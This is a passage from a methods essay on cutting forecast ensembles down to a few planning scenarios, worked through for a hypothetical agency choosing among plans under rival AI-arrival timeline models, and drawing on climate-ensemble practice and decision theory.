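Cutting 1,000 scenarios to four gives 0.998, which is hardly better than using the central point alone. This is a worst case, but Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues give evidence that ensembles with many features usually come close to it. Arrival dates don't have this problem because they lie along a single line. If the agency adds a dozen features, such as chip supply, regulation and the number of leading companies, four scenarios may no longer represent the ensemble usefully. The agency would then do better to choose the two or three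 features that its decision depends on.

### Measuring distance by its effect on the decision

The jump in plan B's score suggests measuring distance in points instead of years. A reduced set is then a good one if every candidate plan gets nearly the same average score on it as on the full ensemble:

error = the largest gap, over all plans, between the average score on the full ensemble and the average score on the reduced set.

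Dupačová and colleagues start from a distance of this kind, then replace it with the more general one because that is easier to calculate and can only overstate the error. Henrion and Römisch's *Problem-based optimal scenario generation and reduction in stochastic programming* proposes returning to estimates that use only data from the problem at hand. It develops these estimates for two-stage problems, in which someone decides now and makes corrections once the uncertainty is resolved.

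For the agency, the method amounts to merging forecasts that give all three plans the same scores. Years 2 and 3 merge, as do years 5 and 6 and all the years from 13 onwards, while year 9 stays separate. Four scenarios, such as 3, 5, 9 and 18 years with weights of 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 4/9, therefore reproduce every plan's average score exactly. No three scenarios can do so, whatever their weights. However, these four summarize the timelines themselves poorly. Replacing each forecast with its scenario shifts it by 4 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the four scenarios that minimize this shift.

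The drawback is that the set fits only the plans used to build it. The revised plan B, which put some money into emergency measures, scores 0 if arrival comes in year 2 and 45 if it comes in year 3. Because the four scenarios represent both years as year 3, they give the plan an average of 56.1 points instead of the true 51.1. An agency that is still developing plans can either redo the reduction for each new one or keep measuring distance in years and accept a rougher answer.

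In *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions*, Baader, Moret and colleagues (2023) choose a few model outputs that officials can act on, such as the share of heating that runs on electricity, and train a decision tree to split the scenarios by those outputs. One of their ensembles has 1,000 runs of a global model, which vary 18 uncertain inputs and all keep warming below 2°C in 2100. Electricity's share of home heating ranges from 14 to 89 per cent across these runs. The tree groups the runs into three storylines that differ in two decisions, how far to electrify heating and how far to electrify industry. Two of the 18 inputs, the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and the response of energy demand to growth, are enough to explain which storyline a run falls into.

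They also use the tree to reduce the 441 designs for a carbon-neutral Europe to three decisions, on bioenergy, storage and electric heating. A Europe that uses little bioenergy has to electrify heating and transport almost completely. The tree thus gives officials a trade-off to debate, which a weighted list of designs would not. Baader and colleagues acknowledge that a tree can show trade-offs only among the outputs somebody chose. An AI agency could try the same approach with outputs such as the staff it would need by year 5 or the date by which a law must be in force, but it would first need a model that produces them.

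### Spanning the range without probabilities

Any weighted reduction depends on its weights. If an official puts the chance of acceleration at 60 per cent instead of one third, and splits the rest evenly, the best three forecasts by distance in years become 3, 18 and 40, and the first carries 73 per cent of the probability. Officials who cannot agree on that chance cannot settle on a set this way, but they may still agree on the range of dates that deserves attention and can pick scenarios that cover it.

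Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, describe two common faults in scenario sets: conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and imbalance, where a set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones. They propose choosing the scenarios that differ most from one another by a stated measure. They found that, by this measure, the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios were not the most diverse set available. This fits Lempert's complaint that the panel avoided deeply unpleasant futures, although a low diversity score cannot show why the storylines were similar.

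A later version of the measure combines two distances:

D = (1 − w) × smallest pairwise distance + w × mean pairwise distance.

The pairwise distances are those between every two scenarios in the set, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, which Eker and Kwakkel set at 0.5. If the scenarios have several outcomes, Eker and Kwakkel rescale each outcome by its lowest and highest values before calculating distances, so that the outcome with the largest numbers doesn't dominate.

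For three dates on a line, the mean distance is always two thirds of the distance between the earliest and the latest, wherever the middle one lies. This part of the score therefore favors the extremes, 2 and 40 years, and has no effect on the choice of the middle scenario. The other part, the smallest distance, favors a middle scenario as far as possible from both ends. The midpoint is 21 years, and the forecast with the largest gap to its nearer end is 18, so the agency gets 2, 18 and 40 years. With w at 0.5, D is (16 + 25.3) ÷ 2, or about 20.7 years.

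On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the middle scenario to the earliest should equal the ratio of the latest to the middle. This gives scenarios at 2, 9 and 40 years, since nine is 4.5 times two and 40 is about 4.4 times nine. A logarithmic scale suits an agency that thinks going from two years to four changes its options as much as going from 20 to 40, which seems closer to how governments experience deadlines. Plain years are better for costs that build up at a steady rate.

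The smallest distance becomes more important with four scenarios. When w is 0.5, the best set is 2, 13, 25 and 40 years. When w is 1, the score depends only on the mean distance, and the best set is 2, 3, 25 and 40 years, where two of the four scenarios are just a year apart.

Diversity scores have a clear advantage over weighted reduction because duplicate forecasts do not affect the selection. If three more groups published forecasts of 2, 3 and 5 years from the same accelerating model, the weight of the early scenario in the distance-based set would rise from 56 to 67 per cent, even if those groups had no new evidence, while the most diverse set would not change.

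They also have a serious weakness. On a single line, the most diverse set always contains the earliest and latest forecasts, which often have the least support. These two also affect which other forecasts are chosen. If the last forecast were 90 years instead of 40, the middle scenario would move from 18 to 25 years, or from 9 to 13 years on a logarithmic scale. The agency should therefore ask whether it believes the two end forecasts before it calculates anything. A forecast that AI will never match people has no defined distance from the others, so the agency has to add that case by hand.

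### Combining diversity with failure

Scenarios chosen only for diversity can include futures that make no difference to any plan, while those chosen only because a plan fails in them may be nearly identical. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to combine the two criteria in one selection method. It applies the method to planning infrastructure that can withstand climate change in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, for which a computer model had produced far more scenarios than planners could use. Carlsen and colleagues searched for a small set that was diverse and also contained the extreme results that make a policy vulnerable. They introduced the criteria one at a time so that planners could see how each changed the selection.

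The agency can do the same with its nine forecasts, measuring distance in years.

| Requirement | Three scenarios chosen | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest diversity | 2, 18, 40 | 20.7 |
| Each plan fails in at least one scenario | 2, 18, 40 | 20.7 |
| Each pattern of failure appears | 2, 6, 40 | 14.7 |

The second requirement does not lower the score, because plans B and C already fail in year 2 and plan A fails in years 18 and 40. The third is stricter, because the set must include one scenario in which plans B and C both fail, one in which only B fails and one in which only A fails. Meeting it lowers the score by six points but gives the agency a scenario in which only the slow institution arrives too late. The resulting set, 2, 6 and 40, is also the one that scores best on a logarithmic scale. Information about the plans therefore settles the disagreement about scale, which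 could not be settled without it.

Eker and Kwakkel apply the criteria separately, first filtering for scenarios with bad results and then choosing a diverse set from those. They object to an earlier study's method of picking a few values by hand from the ranges in which one policy failed, because it is subjective, looks only at severe cases, and may overlook policies with different weaknesses. They tested their alternative on the lake problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release each year. Pollution brings economic benefits, but above a threshold it damages the lake irreversibly.

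Eker and Kwakkel combined five random policies with 500 sets of conditions, which gave 2,500 scenarios. The filter kept a scenario only if all four outcomes (pollution, economic benefit, stability of policy and reliability) were in the worse half of their range, and 206 scenarios passed. They then scored all of the roughly 72 million possible sets of four for diversity and chose the most diverse set. As a check, they ran PRIM, the box-finding algorithm, on the same data. One box held 98.5 per cent of the 206 scenarios, so the filter and PRIM selected much the same region. PRIM gives the limits of that region, and the diversity score is used to choose a fixed number of scenarios inside it.

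They used the four scenarios to generate policies and tested those policies in 1,000 further scenarios. The results were more varied and mostly more robust than those of policies designed for a single reference scenario. Then they repeated the exercise with four scenarios drawn at random from the 2,500.

| | Filtered and diverse scenarios | Random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Policies with reliability above 80% | 37 | 53 |
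| In the better half on all four objectives, by average and spread | 1 | 1 |
| In the better half on all four objectives, by largest regret | 2 | 2 |

The careful selection produced a higher proportion of good policies, but only because it produced fewer policies overall. Eker and Kwakkel conclude that careful selection was not significantly better than random choice for this problem. They think the four random scenarios happened to cover the range fairly well, and that the town's own pollution matters more than outside conditions in the lake model.

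This result suggests that using a formula to choose scenarios may not improve a plan, although it comes from one random draw on one artificial problem. Random choice would be riskier with the agency's list. Of the 84 possible sets of three forecasts from the nine, 35 (42 per cent) include neither year 2 nor year 3, and a planner who drew one of those sets would see no weakness in plan C. Random selection may work well enough with thousands of scenarios and a model that responds smoothly, but it may not with few forecasts and sharp thresholds.

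The agency also needs a looser filter than the one used for the lake, which would leave nothing because no forecast on the agency's list is bad for all three plans. If the agency keeps every forecast in which at least one plan fails, it drops only year 9. The most diverse set is still 2, 18 and 40 when diversity is measured in years, but on a logarithmic scale it changes from 2, 9 and 40 to 2, 13 and 40.

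### Grids and morphological tables

For much longer, workshop groups have chosen scenarios by hand to span a range of futures. The best-known technique is a grid with two axes, which began at the oil company Shell. *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) describes how participants list the factors that might shape the future and choose the two that are most uncertain and important, sometimes by distributing 25 poker chips among the factors. Each chosen factor becomes an axis with two extremes, and the group writes a story for each of the grid's four corners.

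For AI, one axis might be whether present methods are enough and the other how quickly firms adopt new systems. The four corners are easy to remember and clearly different. But the grid gives them equal space, even though two may be nearly the same. If present methods stall for decades, how quickly firms would adopt AGI makes little difference during that time. Seeve also reports that workshop members sometimes distrust the axes, and that two extremes can polarise the discussion. A timeline grid would also have no obvious place for an arrival in year 9.

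Morphological analysis allows more than two factors. The group makes a table with a column for each factor and lists its possible levels there. A scenario is any choice of one level from every column. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) gives the example of a Finnish electricity company with six factors, such as regulation, prices and competition. Three of the factors have four levels and the other three have three levels, which makes 4³ × 3³, or 1,728, combinations. Ten factors with four levels each would make over a million.

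To cut these down, experts rate how well each pair of levels fits together. The electricity company's table has 183 such pairs, far fewer than its 1,728 combinations. A computer adds up the ratings for each combination and keeps the most consistent combinations. Some versions throw out every combination that contains even one bad pair. Seeve and Vilkkumaa think this discards interesting futures, so they add the ratings instead. Neither version detects a contradiction that appears only when three levels are combined.

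Choosing the most diverse combinations can leave out some levels altogether. For example, the agency's diverse set in years, 2, 18 and 40, includes no forecast from the steady trend. Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead look for the smallest set in which every level appears at least once, and among such sets they prefer the one whose least consistent member is as consistent as possible. They used this method with Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. It prevents the calculation from dropping a possibility that someone raised in the workshop, but it treats every level as equally worth including.

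### Choosing the number of scenarios

Most scenario projects settle on three to five scenarios. A two-by-two grid always gives four. A morphological table requires at least as many scenarios as there are entries in its longest column, so if the agency lists four periods for the arrival of AI, it needs at least four scenarios to cover them. Eker and Kwakkel describe another approach, which treats two scenarios as equivalent when the weighted difference between their outcomes is below a threshold, then takes one scenario from each group of equivalents. The agency has to decide only how small a difference it can ignore, and that threshold determines the number of scenarios.

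The distance methods show what each extra scenario adds. For the nine forecasts, measured in years, the figures are as follows.

| Number of scenarios | Average distance to the nearest one | Smallest gap in the most diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | – |
| 2 | 4.4 | 38 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 7 |

The third scenario cuts the average distance by two years, and the fourth and fifth cut it by well under one year each. As scenarios are added, those in the diverse set move closer together and begin to repeat each other. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) found the same tension between coverage and redundancy in six major sets of global scenarios, although all six did relatively well on diversity.

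On these figures alone, three scenarios would be enough for the agency. Its plans are a reason to add a fourth, because only a set of four reproduces all three average scores. Adding a case in which AI never arrives would bring the total to five. If staff have time to work out budgets and legal powers for only four, the agency could drop the 9-year scenario, in which no plan fails, but it would have to reassign that scenario's one-ninth share of the probability.

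## Whether reduction suits disagreement about model structure

Reduction is easiest to justify when forecasts cluster around a common centre, because one scenario near the middle then resembles many of them. Forecasts from rival structures may have no common centre. In the agency's example, forecasts average 3.3 years under the accelerating structure and 27.7 years under the structure that needs a new method. The midpoint of these averages is 15.5 years, but neither structure has a forecast between years 5 and 18, so the midpoint describes a future that both groups of forecasters reject. Averaging the logarithms instead gives about 9 years, which falls in the same gap.

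Plan B, the institution that takes eight years to build, scores 100 at 15.5 years, against 80 for plan C and 20 for plan A. But it scores 0 on every forecast from the accelerating structure. If the agency averages the scores instead of the dates, with half the weight on each structure, plan B gets 50 points, plan C 48 and plan A 35. Plan B still leads, but by less than two points instead of 20, and the agency can see that it has an even chance of getting nothing from the plan.

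*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives two reasons why climate scientists average their models anyway. Combined projections compare well with the average accuracy of the individual models, and modellers believe that policy-makers need a single projection. The first reason holds even in the agency's example. If AI arrives in year 3, the midpoint of 15.5 is wrong by 12.5 years, a squared error of 156. The two structures' averages are wrong by 0.3 and 24.7 years, and their squared errors average 304. The midpoint's squared error is lower than this average whatever the true date, but an agency that relied on the midpoint would still have a half-built institution in year 3.

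*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* says that how to combine climate projections into one trajectory is an unresolved problem, and recommends choosing policy with the understanding that any of the models may be correct. An agency that accepts this can keep a scenario for every model structure, assign weights to the structures, search all of them for ways its policy could fail, or leave the forecasts unreduced.

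### A scenario for every structure

Keeping one scenario per model structure requires no agreement on weights and ensures that the plan includes every coherent account of AI progress. Distance-based reduction can leave one out, as it does for the agency, where its best three scenarios, at 5, 18 and 40 years, include none from the steady trend.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lends this approach some support. Participants increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several models, and they saw this as an advantage, partly because different questions call for different models. A regulator judging whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while someone choosing among safety measures needs one that gets the causes of harm right.

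But keeping one scenario per structure removes the disagreement about parameters. Suppose the agency keeps the median forecast from each structure, which gives 3, 9 and 25 years. Each plan then fails in one of the three scenarios. On the full list, plan C fails in two cases out of nine, and plans A and B fail in four each. Plan C's advantage disappears in the reduced set because year 3 also represents year 5, when plan C succeeds, and year 9 also represents year 6, when plan B fails.

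The rule also gives people an incentive to propose more structures, since each new one gets a scenario however weak its support. The agency therefore needs entry requirements. It could require that a structure's mechanism has been written down, that it reproduces the progress seen so far, and that at least one forecaster is willing to defend it. All three structures in the example would meet these requirements, but applying them involves some judgement about plausibility, which the method was supposed to avoid.

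### Weights for the structures

The case for weights comes from decision theory. A planner who wants the option with the best expected result needs a probability for every outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, calls the predictive probability density essential for calculating expected results. It also notes that one model may be best in some circumstances and poor in others, which is a reason to combine models instead of choosing one.

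Bayesian model averaging is a standard way to do it. Each structure k starts with a weight. When data arrive, the analyst multiplies the weight by the probability that the structure gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The combined forecast is

P(arrival by year t) = Σ weight of k × P(arrival by t, according to k).

This mixes the probabilities and leaves the dates unchanged, so the gap between them remains. If the accelerating and new-method structures each get half the weight, the chance of arrival is 50 per cent by year 5 and still 50 per cent by year 17. The agency can then reduce the mixture with any of the weighted methods.

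In weather forecasting, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, this kind of averaging has given well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models. Weather forecasters can check their results every day, but AI forecasters have never seen an arrival, and their evidence only weakly distinguishes between model structures. The accelerating and constant trends in task length differ by only about 30 per cent after a year, well inside METR's usual margin of a factor of two either way. If errors in the logarithm of task length are normally distributed and that margin covers 95 per cent of them, even a measurement exactly where the accelerating trend predicts would raise that trend's weight only from 50 to about 57 per cent, so two officials who began 20 points apart would still disagree.

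*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes the same problem in a field with far more data. Insurers in the United States buy estimates of how often hurricanes will hit the coast, and one leading supplier averages 13 models. Some count past landfalls, while others predict storms in the Atlantic and estimate what share will reach land. The models are also based on incompatible explanations of why the 1970s and 1980s were quiet. Some assume the lull was part of a natural cycle and will return, and others attribute it to particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, and include no such return.

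The supplier sets the weights by testing the models against past storms, but the main database holds only about 300, a third of them major. The result also depends on the scoring rule, and there are enough rules that one could be found to support almost any reasonable answer. Roussos and colleagues conclude that averages are a reliable guide only when the uncertainty is known to be small, there are enough data to score the models, and different scoring rules agree. Forecasts of AI timelines meet none of these conditions.

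### Searching across all the models

The next response is to look for a plan that works whichever structure is right. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues build sets of rival models and run them together, using switches to treat structure as one more uncertain factor. The main attraction of this approach is that people can argue about which plan to choose rather than which model.

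In their study of Ebola in West Africa, for example, they forecast on 4 November 2014 that there would be between 17,000 and 40,000 cases by the end of the year, and between 18,000 and 50,000 by the following July. The top of each range was more than twice the bottom. Even so, the runs supported the fairly definite conclusion that a massive deployment could curb the outbreak by January and make mass vaccination unnecessary. In a study of population ageing in the Netherlands, a retirement age tied to life expectancy did better across the runs than two other policies, though health costs remained unsustainable.

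Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, criticize scenario work for giving too little attention to plausible alternative forms of a model. A search with switches addresses this, and is most useful when the analysts can find a plan that holds under every structure. Each of the agency's three plans fails under at least one structure. A search can reveal this without any weights, but it does not determine which failure to accept.

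The number of runs per model can also act as an unnoticed weight in a search. Suppose an analyst runs the accelerating model 1,000 times because it is fast, and the other two 100 times each. Plan B then fails in 86 per cent of the runs, compared with 44 per cent if each model has an equal share of them. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, warns that such percentages are frequencies over runs, not probabilities of scenarios.

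Ross also objects to reporting the results of many runs as a single band, which shows how far outcomes vary but not why. He uses a table in which experts score how strongly the state of each factor favours or hinders the possible states of the others. An analyst can hold one version of this table fixed throughout a run, as one "world", or draw the table at random from an uncertain range to look for rare outcomes. The agency could likewise report failures for each structure separately before pooling them. The paper's own illustration is weaker evidence because it has not been peer reviewed and its data come from AI-simulated expert panels. It also changes the strength of the shocks along with the table, so a difference between worlds cannot be attributed to structure alone.

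Pruyt and colleagues accept that their approach can make the analysis harder to do and the results harder to explain. They also report that the most extreme outcomes in the Dutch study were practically impossible, because they had deliberately left out the policy changes that a government would make along the way. A planner who guards against every run in which the plan fails may therefore be preparing for futures that could not realistically happen.

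### Keeping the whole distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that planners should work with a wide distribution rather than compress it. To show the harm of compression, he divides Kokotajlo's earlier forecast into US presidential terms. It gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A planner who treated arrival in the next term as certain because it is the most likely would lose the chance to hedge against an early arrival and the opportunities that a late one would bring.

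Ord expects officials to make two mistakes when they hear that the range is wide. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who is told that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on because experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which he thinks probably won't happen until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

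Ord's argument also supports slow projects. A book takes about five years to have any influence, and he puts the chance that transformative AI arrives sooner at one in five, so writing the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He adds that a late arrival would come in a different world, perhaps with different leading companies and core technologies, and after changes of government. A planning scenario for year 25 therefore needs a different description of the world from one for year 3.

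The agency can score its plans directly against Ord's distribution. The curve that fits his early years gives a 35 per cent chance of arrival before year 8, when plan B begins to work. Plan B's expected score is about 65, plan C's is 59 and plan A's is 33. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, plan A scores roughly 42 and the other two score 33 each. The two men forecast different events, so the scores do not compare their views exactly. But the best plan differs between the two distributions, so an agency that keeps whole distributions still has to decide whose to use. Ord remarks that one could do a lot worse than mix the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, but the agency would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

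Ord's division into presidential terms already reduces the forecast to four periods with probabilities attached. His objection is decisive against using a single date but much weaker against using a small weighted set. There is no reason to reduce the distribution when a calculation can use all of it, as with these expected scores. Reduction becomes necessary later, when staff have to write budgets and legal powers for particular futures.

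### The weight at which the choice changes

Officials who can't agree on weights may not need to. Guivarch and colleagues describe *crossover points*, the combinations of values at which two options are equally good and the preferred one changes. Analysts have used them to compare ways of storing water underground and the effects of changing diets on water use. The agency can calculate them for its structures. Let w be the weight on the accelerating structure, with the rest split equally between the other two. The expected scores are

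A = 30 + 20w

B = 83.3 × (1 − w)

C = 70 − 53.3w.

Plans B and C are equally good at the familiar threshold of 44 per cent, and plans C and A at about 55 per cent. An official who puts the probability at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent have very different views about AI, but both should vote for plan B.

The equal split is an assumption, and the thresholds move if it changes.

| How the remaining weight is divided | B gives way to C at | C gives way to A at |
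|---|---|---|
| All on the steady trend | 29% | 38% |
| Equally | 44% | 55% |
| All on the new-method structure | 55% | 64% |

Below 29 per cent, plan B is best however the officials divide the rest, and above 64 per cent, plan A is best. Between those figures, they have to discuss both weights. The thresholds also depend on the scores. If the finished institution is worth 90 points instead of 100, the first threshold in the equal split falls from 44 to 23 per cent, so better information about how well the institution would work might help the agency more than another forecast.

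Thresholds help less when an official is too unsure of the weight to say whether it is above or below the threshold. Roussos and colleagues offer a method for this case, the confidence approach, which they take from the decision theorist Brian Hill. The decision-maker writes down a series of ranges for the uncertain probability, each inside the next. A wider range deserves at least as much confidence as a narrower one, because it excludes less. Next, the decision-maker judges the stakes and how much confidence they require, and uses the narrowest range that provides it. The decision-maker can then choose among the options using any of several rules. Roussos and colleagues use one that compares the options by their lowest expected result anywhere in the range.

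An invented insurance contract, for example, pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes. Ten models put the probability between 0.61 and 0.92 per cent, and their weighted average of 0.72 per cent gives a minimum price of $5,720. Some real insurers distrust such averages and inflate them. Doubling this one would raise the price to $6,440. The confidence approach, at a medium level of confidence, uses a range from 0.68 to 0.76 per cent and gives a price of $5,760. It allows for the disagreement among the models but raises the price far less than doubling does.

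The agency could apply the same rule to the weight on the accelerating structure, again splitting the rest equally.

| Range for the weight | Plan A, lowest expected score | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one third | 36.7 | 55.6 | 52.2 | B |
| 25 to 40% | 35.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 | B |
| 20 to 50% | 34.0 | 41.7 | 43.3 | C |
| 0 to 100% | 30.0 | 0 | 16.7 | A |

As the agency demands more confidence, its choice moves from the slow institution to the staged programme and then to the emergency measures. Plan A ranks first in the last row only because it is never very bad. Officials may find it easier to agree on "somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent" than on a single number, though they still have to agree on where the range ends. Lowering the top end from 45 to 44 per cent would change the choice from C to B.

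### What climate modellers learned about counting models

Climate researchers have chosen among rival models for decades. Their main archive is an "ensemble of opportunity", which accepts every model that follows the submission rules. Models with different names can share ancestors and even code. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* treats agreement between models as a sign of robustness only if the models are independent. Models that share a mistake can also agree, which qualifies the claim in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that agreement across models may matter more for decisions than accuracy.

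Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, measured how much the copying matters. They compared the models' maps of average temperature and air pressure for 1905 to 2005, and grouped models whose maps were very similar. In the latest archive, 218 simulations from 37 named models fell into 19 groups. In the previous archive, 75 simulations from 29 models fell into 20 groups, so the latest archive has many more simulations but no more independent models.

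They then counted each group once, choosing a member at random 10,000 times, and looked at how much warming the models predict if carbon dioxide doubles. The median for the newer archive fell by 0.43°C, to 3.44°C, because the models that predict more warming happened to belong to larger groups. In the older archive the same correction moved the median by only 0.11°C. Duplication therefore does not always distort a result, but finding out whether it does requires checking.

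In the agency's example, if another team published forecasts of 2, 3 and 5 years from the same accelerating model, and the agency weighted all 12 forecasts equally, the accelerating structure's share would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. This would pass the first threshold and change the best plan from B to C without any new evidence. The agency could prevent this by giving each model structure equal weight, however many forecasts use it.

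Deciding which models belong to a family still takes judgement. Merrifield and colleagues call their cut-off subjective. One Australian model fell outside the family they expected because it used an older atmospheric component. Two Japanese models shared an atmospheric component but produced such different maps that they counted as independent. The agency could likewise compare outputs by feeding the same assumptions into each timeline model and checking which ones give nearly the same probabilities for every year.

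The same paper offers a way to choose three to five models by independence, performance and spread together. The user sets the weight of each criterion, and the program finds the best set for those weights. Applying the criteria one at a time can leave models that are near-copies of one another if performance comes first, or extreme models that may be unrealistic if spread comes first. Merrifield and colleagues cite one study in which independence mattered more than performance for preserving the range in a small set, and another in which models picked by performance sometimes reproduced the full ensemble's average worse than randomly chosen models did. An AI agency can judge independence and spread but has very little to judge performance by. Even climate researchers still debate whether to weight models by their agreement with observations, as Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) acknowledge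 in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faced a similar choice in its 2022 report on cutting emissions. From more than a thousand assessed pathways, it chose five to illustrate different strategies for limiting warming, such as heavy use of renewables, low demand for energy, or large-scale removal of carbon dioxide. The number of pathways of each kind in the database would have been a poor guide to importance, because it partly reflects which modelling teams submitted the most runs. The panel's approach resembles keeping one scenario per model structure. However, likelihood matters more for the AI scenarios, because a government can choose to rely on renewables but cannot choose whether present AI methods will stall.

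When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its emissions scenarios in 2000 without probabilities, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would assign their own with less knowledge. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which have no frequencies like those in the natural sciences. For AI, Schneider's argument seems stronger on the technical question of whether present methods suffice, because an agency that refuses to give even a rough probability range is likely to treat the competing model structures as equally probable without saying so. Grübler and Nakićenović's reply seems stronger on whether governments will slow development. The agency may itself influence that decision, so it should keep it as a condition of the scenarios rather than assign it a probability.

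### Where the analogy fails

Climate models differ in how they represent clouds or vegetation, but they share well-tested physics, and researchers can compare them with more than a century of observations. AI timeline models share no agreed mechanism. In the middle 90 per cent of the newer climate models, doubling carbon dioxide causes between about 2.4 and 5.5°C of warming, a range of a little over a factor of two. The agency's forecasts differ by a factor of 20, even without counting the possibility that AI never arrives. Averaging climate models at least gives a climate that the shared physics permits, but if two AI timeline models have different structures, there may be no mechanism that would produce their average.

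Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to undergo the kind of adversarial testing that climate models receive, which includes attacking their core assumptions and systematically comparing their predictions with outcomes. This would catch errors such as leaving out diminishing returns, but it would not supply a mechanism that nobody has proposed.

Some critics think that even climate ensembles give only a "non-discountable envelope", a set of outcomes that planners must not ignore. On this view, no model offers a reliable central estimate, and further exploration would probably widen the range. A decision with very high stakes would then need a range wider than the models support. Roussos and colleagues call this view extreme but treat it as a useful limiting case. The view seems more reasonable for AI timelines than for climate.

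A small allowance for an unknown mechanism can change the agency's decision. With equal weights on the three structures, plan B leads plan C by 3.3 points. Suppose the agency reserves some probability for a mechanism that nobody has modelled and that would bring arrival in year 4 or later but before year 8. Under that mechanism, plan C scores 50 and plan B scores 0. If the reserved share is just over 6 per cent, plan C becomes the better choice.

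Climate scientists make a much larger allowance. Roussos and colleagues report that, for some quantities, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes the range containing the middle 90 per cent of model results and calls it only "likely", meaning a probability above 66 per cent. This leaves a probability of up to a third that the result falls outside the range. It would be odd for an AI agency to trust its models more than climate scientists trust theirs. Plan B's narrow lead is therefore no reason to choose it over plan C, although an unknown mechanism could also delay arrival and favour plan B.

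### When reduction is defensible

Whether a small set of scenarios can represent rival model structures depends mostly on whether it preserves the points where the decision changes. The agency can check this by giving each kept scenario the combined weight of the forecasts it represents, then varying the weight on the accelerating structure as before.

| Scenarios kept | Plan B best | Plan C best | Plan A best |
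|---|---|---|---|
| All nine forecasts | Under 44% | 44 to 55% | Above 55% |
| 3, 9 and 25 years (the median of each structure) | Under 57% | Never | Above 57% |
| 5, 18 and 40 years (smallest distance) | Never | Any weight under 100% | Never alone |
| 3, 5, 9 and 18 years (forecasts with the same scores merged) | Under 44% | 44 to 55% | Above 55% |

The two sets of three would mislead officials in opposite ways. One removes plan C from consideration, while the other makes it the right answer for almost everyone and so makes the dispute about acceleration seem not to matter. Both errors arise because a forecast in which a plan fails now counts under a date on which it succeeds, or the reverse. The weights are the same in every row, so they don't cause either error.

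The set of four scenarios works however the model structures are weighted, because the merged forecasts have identical scores. Its 5-year scenario stands for one forecast from the accelerating structure and one from the steady trend, so the agency must record how much of the scenario's weight came from each. It can then recalculate that weight to match any official's opinion of the structures.

Reduction across rival structures is defensible under these conditions:

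- The agency combines probabilities or scores and never averages the dates themselves.
- Near-copies of a model share one vote.
- Any structure that would change the choice of plan keeps a scenario of its own, or a recorded share of one.
- The choice of plan holds over the whole range of weights that officials consider reasonable, or the agency publishes the thresholds beside the scenarios.
- The plan's lead survives a serious allowance for a mechanism outside all the models, or the plan is cheap to reverse.

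Plan B meets the fourth condition for an agency whose officials all give acceleration a weight below 29 per cent. It does not clearly meet the fifth, because eight years of building an institution is hard to undo. If officials' weights run from 20 to 60 per cent, no single plan is best across that range, and shortening the list of dates cannot change that. The agency should then show officials how all three plans perform under each model structure, along with the thresholds, and ask which failure they are prepared to risk.

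## Testing the reduced set and revising it

A reduced set works if the agency would choose the same plan with it as with the full ensemble. To test this, the agency can score every plan on both and compare the results. In the example, the scores on the full ensemble already exist. An agency that lacks them can test a few contrasting plans before relying on the reduced set for the others.

### Comparing scores and ranks

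Two sets of scenarios can give the plans different scores and still put them in the same order. McPhail and colleagues therefore measure the two effects separately. For scores, they take the percentage by which each plan's result differs between the sets, and average it over all the plans. For order, they use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares the plans two at a time. A pair is concordant if both sets put the same plan ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

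τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs.

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. A version called tau-b corrects for ties.

The agency's three plans make three pairs. On the full ensemble the order by average score is B, C, A.

| Scenarios | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Order | Average difference in score | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine forecasts | 36.7 | 55.6 | 52.2 | B, C, A | – | – |
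| 3, 9, 25 (structure medians, equal weights) | 40.0 | 66.7 | 43.3 | B, C, A | 15% | 1 |
| 3, 6, 25 (equal weights) | 40.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | C, A, B | 22% | −0.33 |
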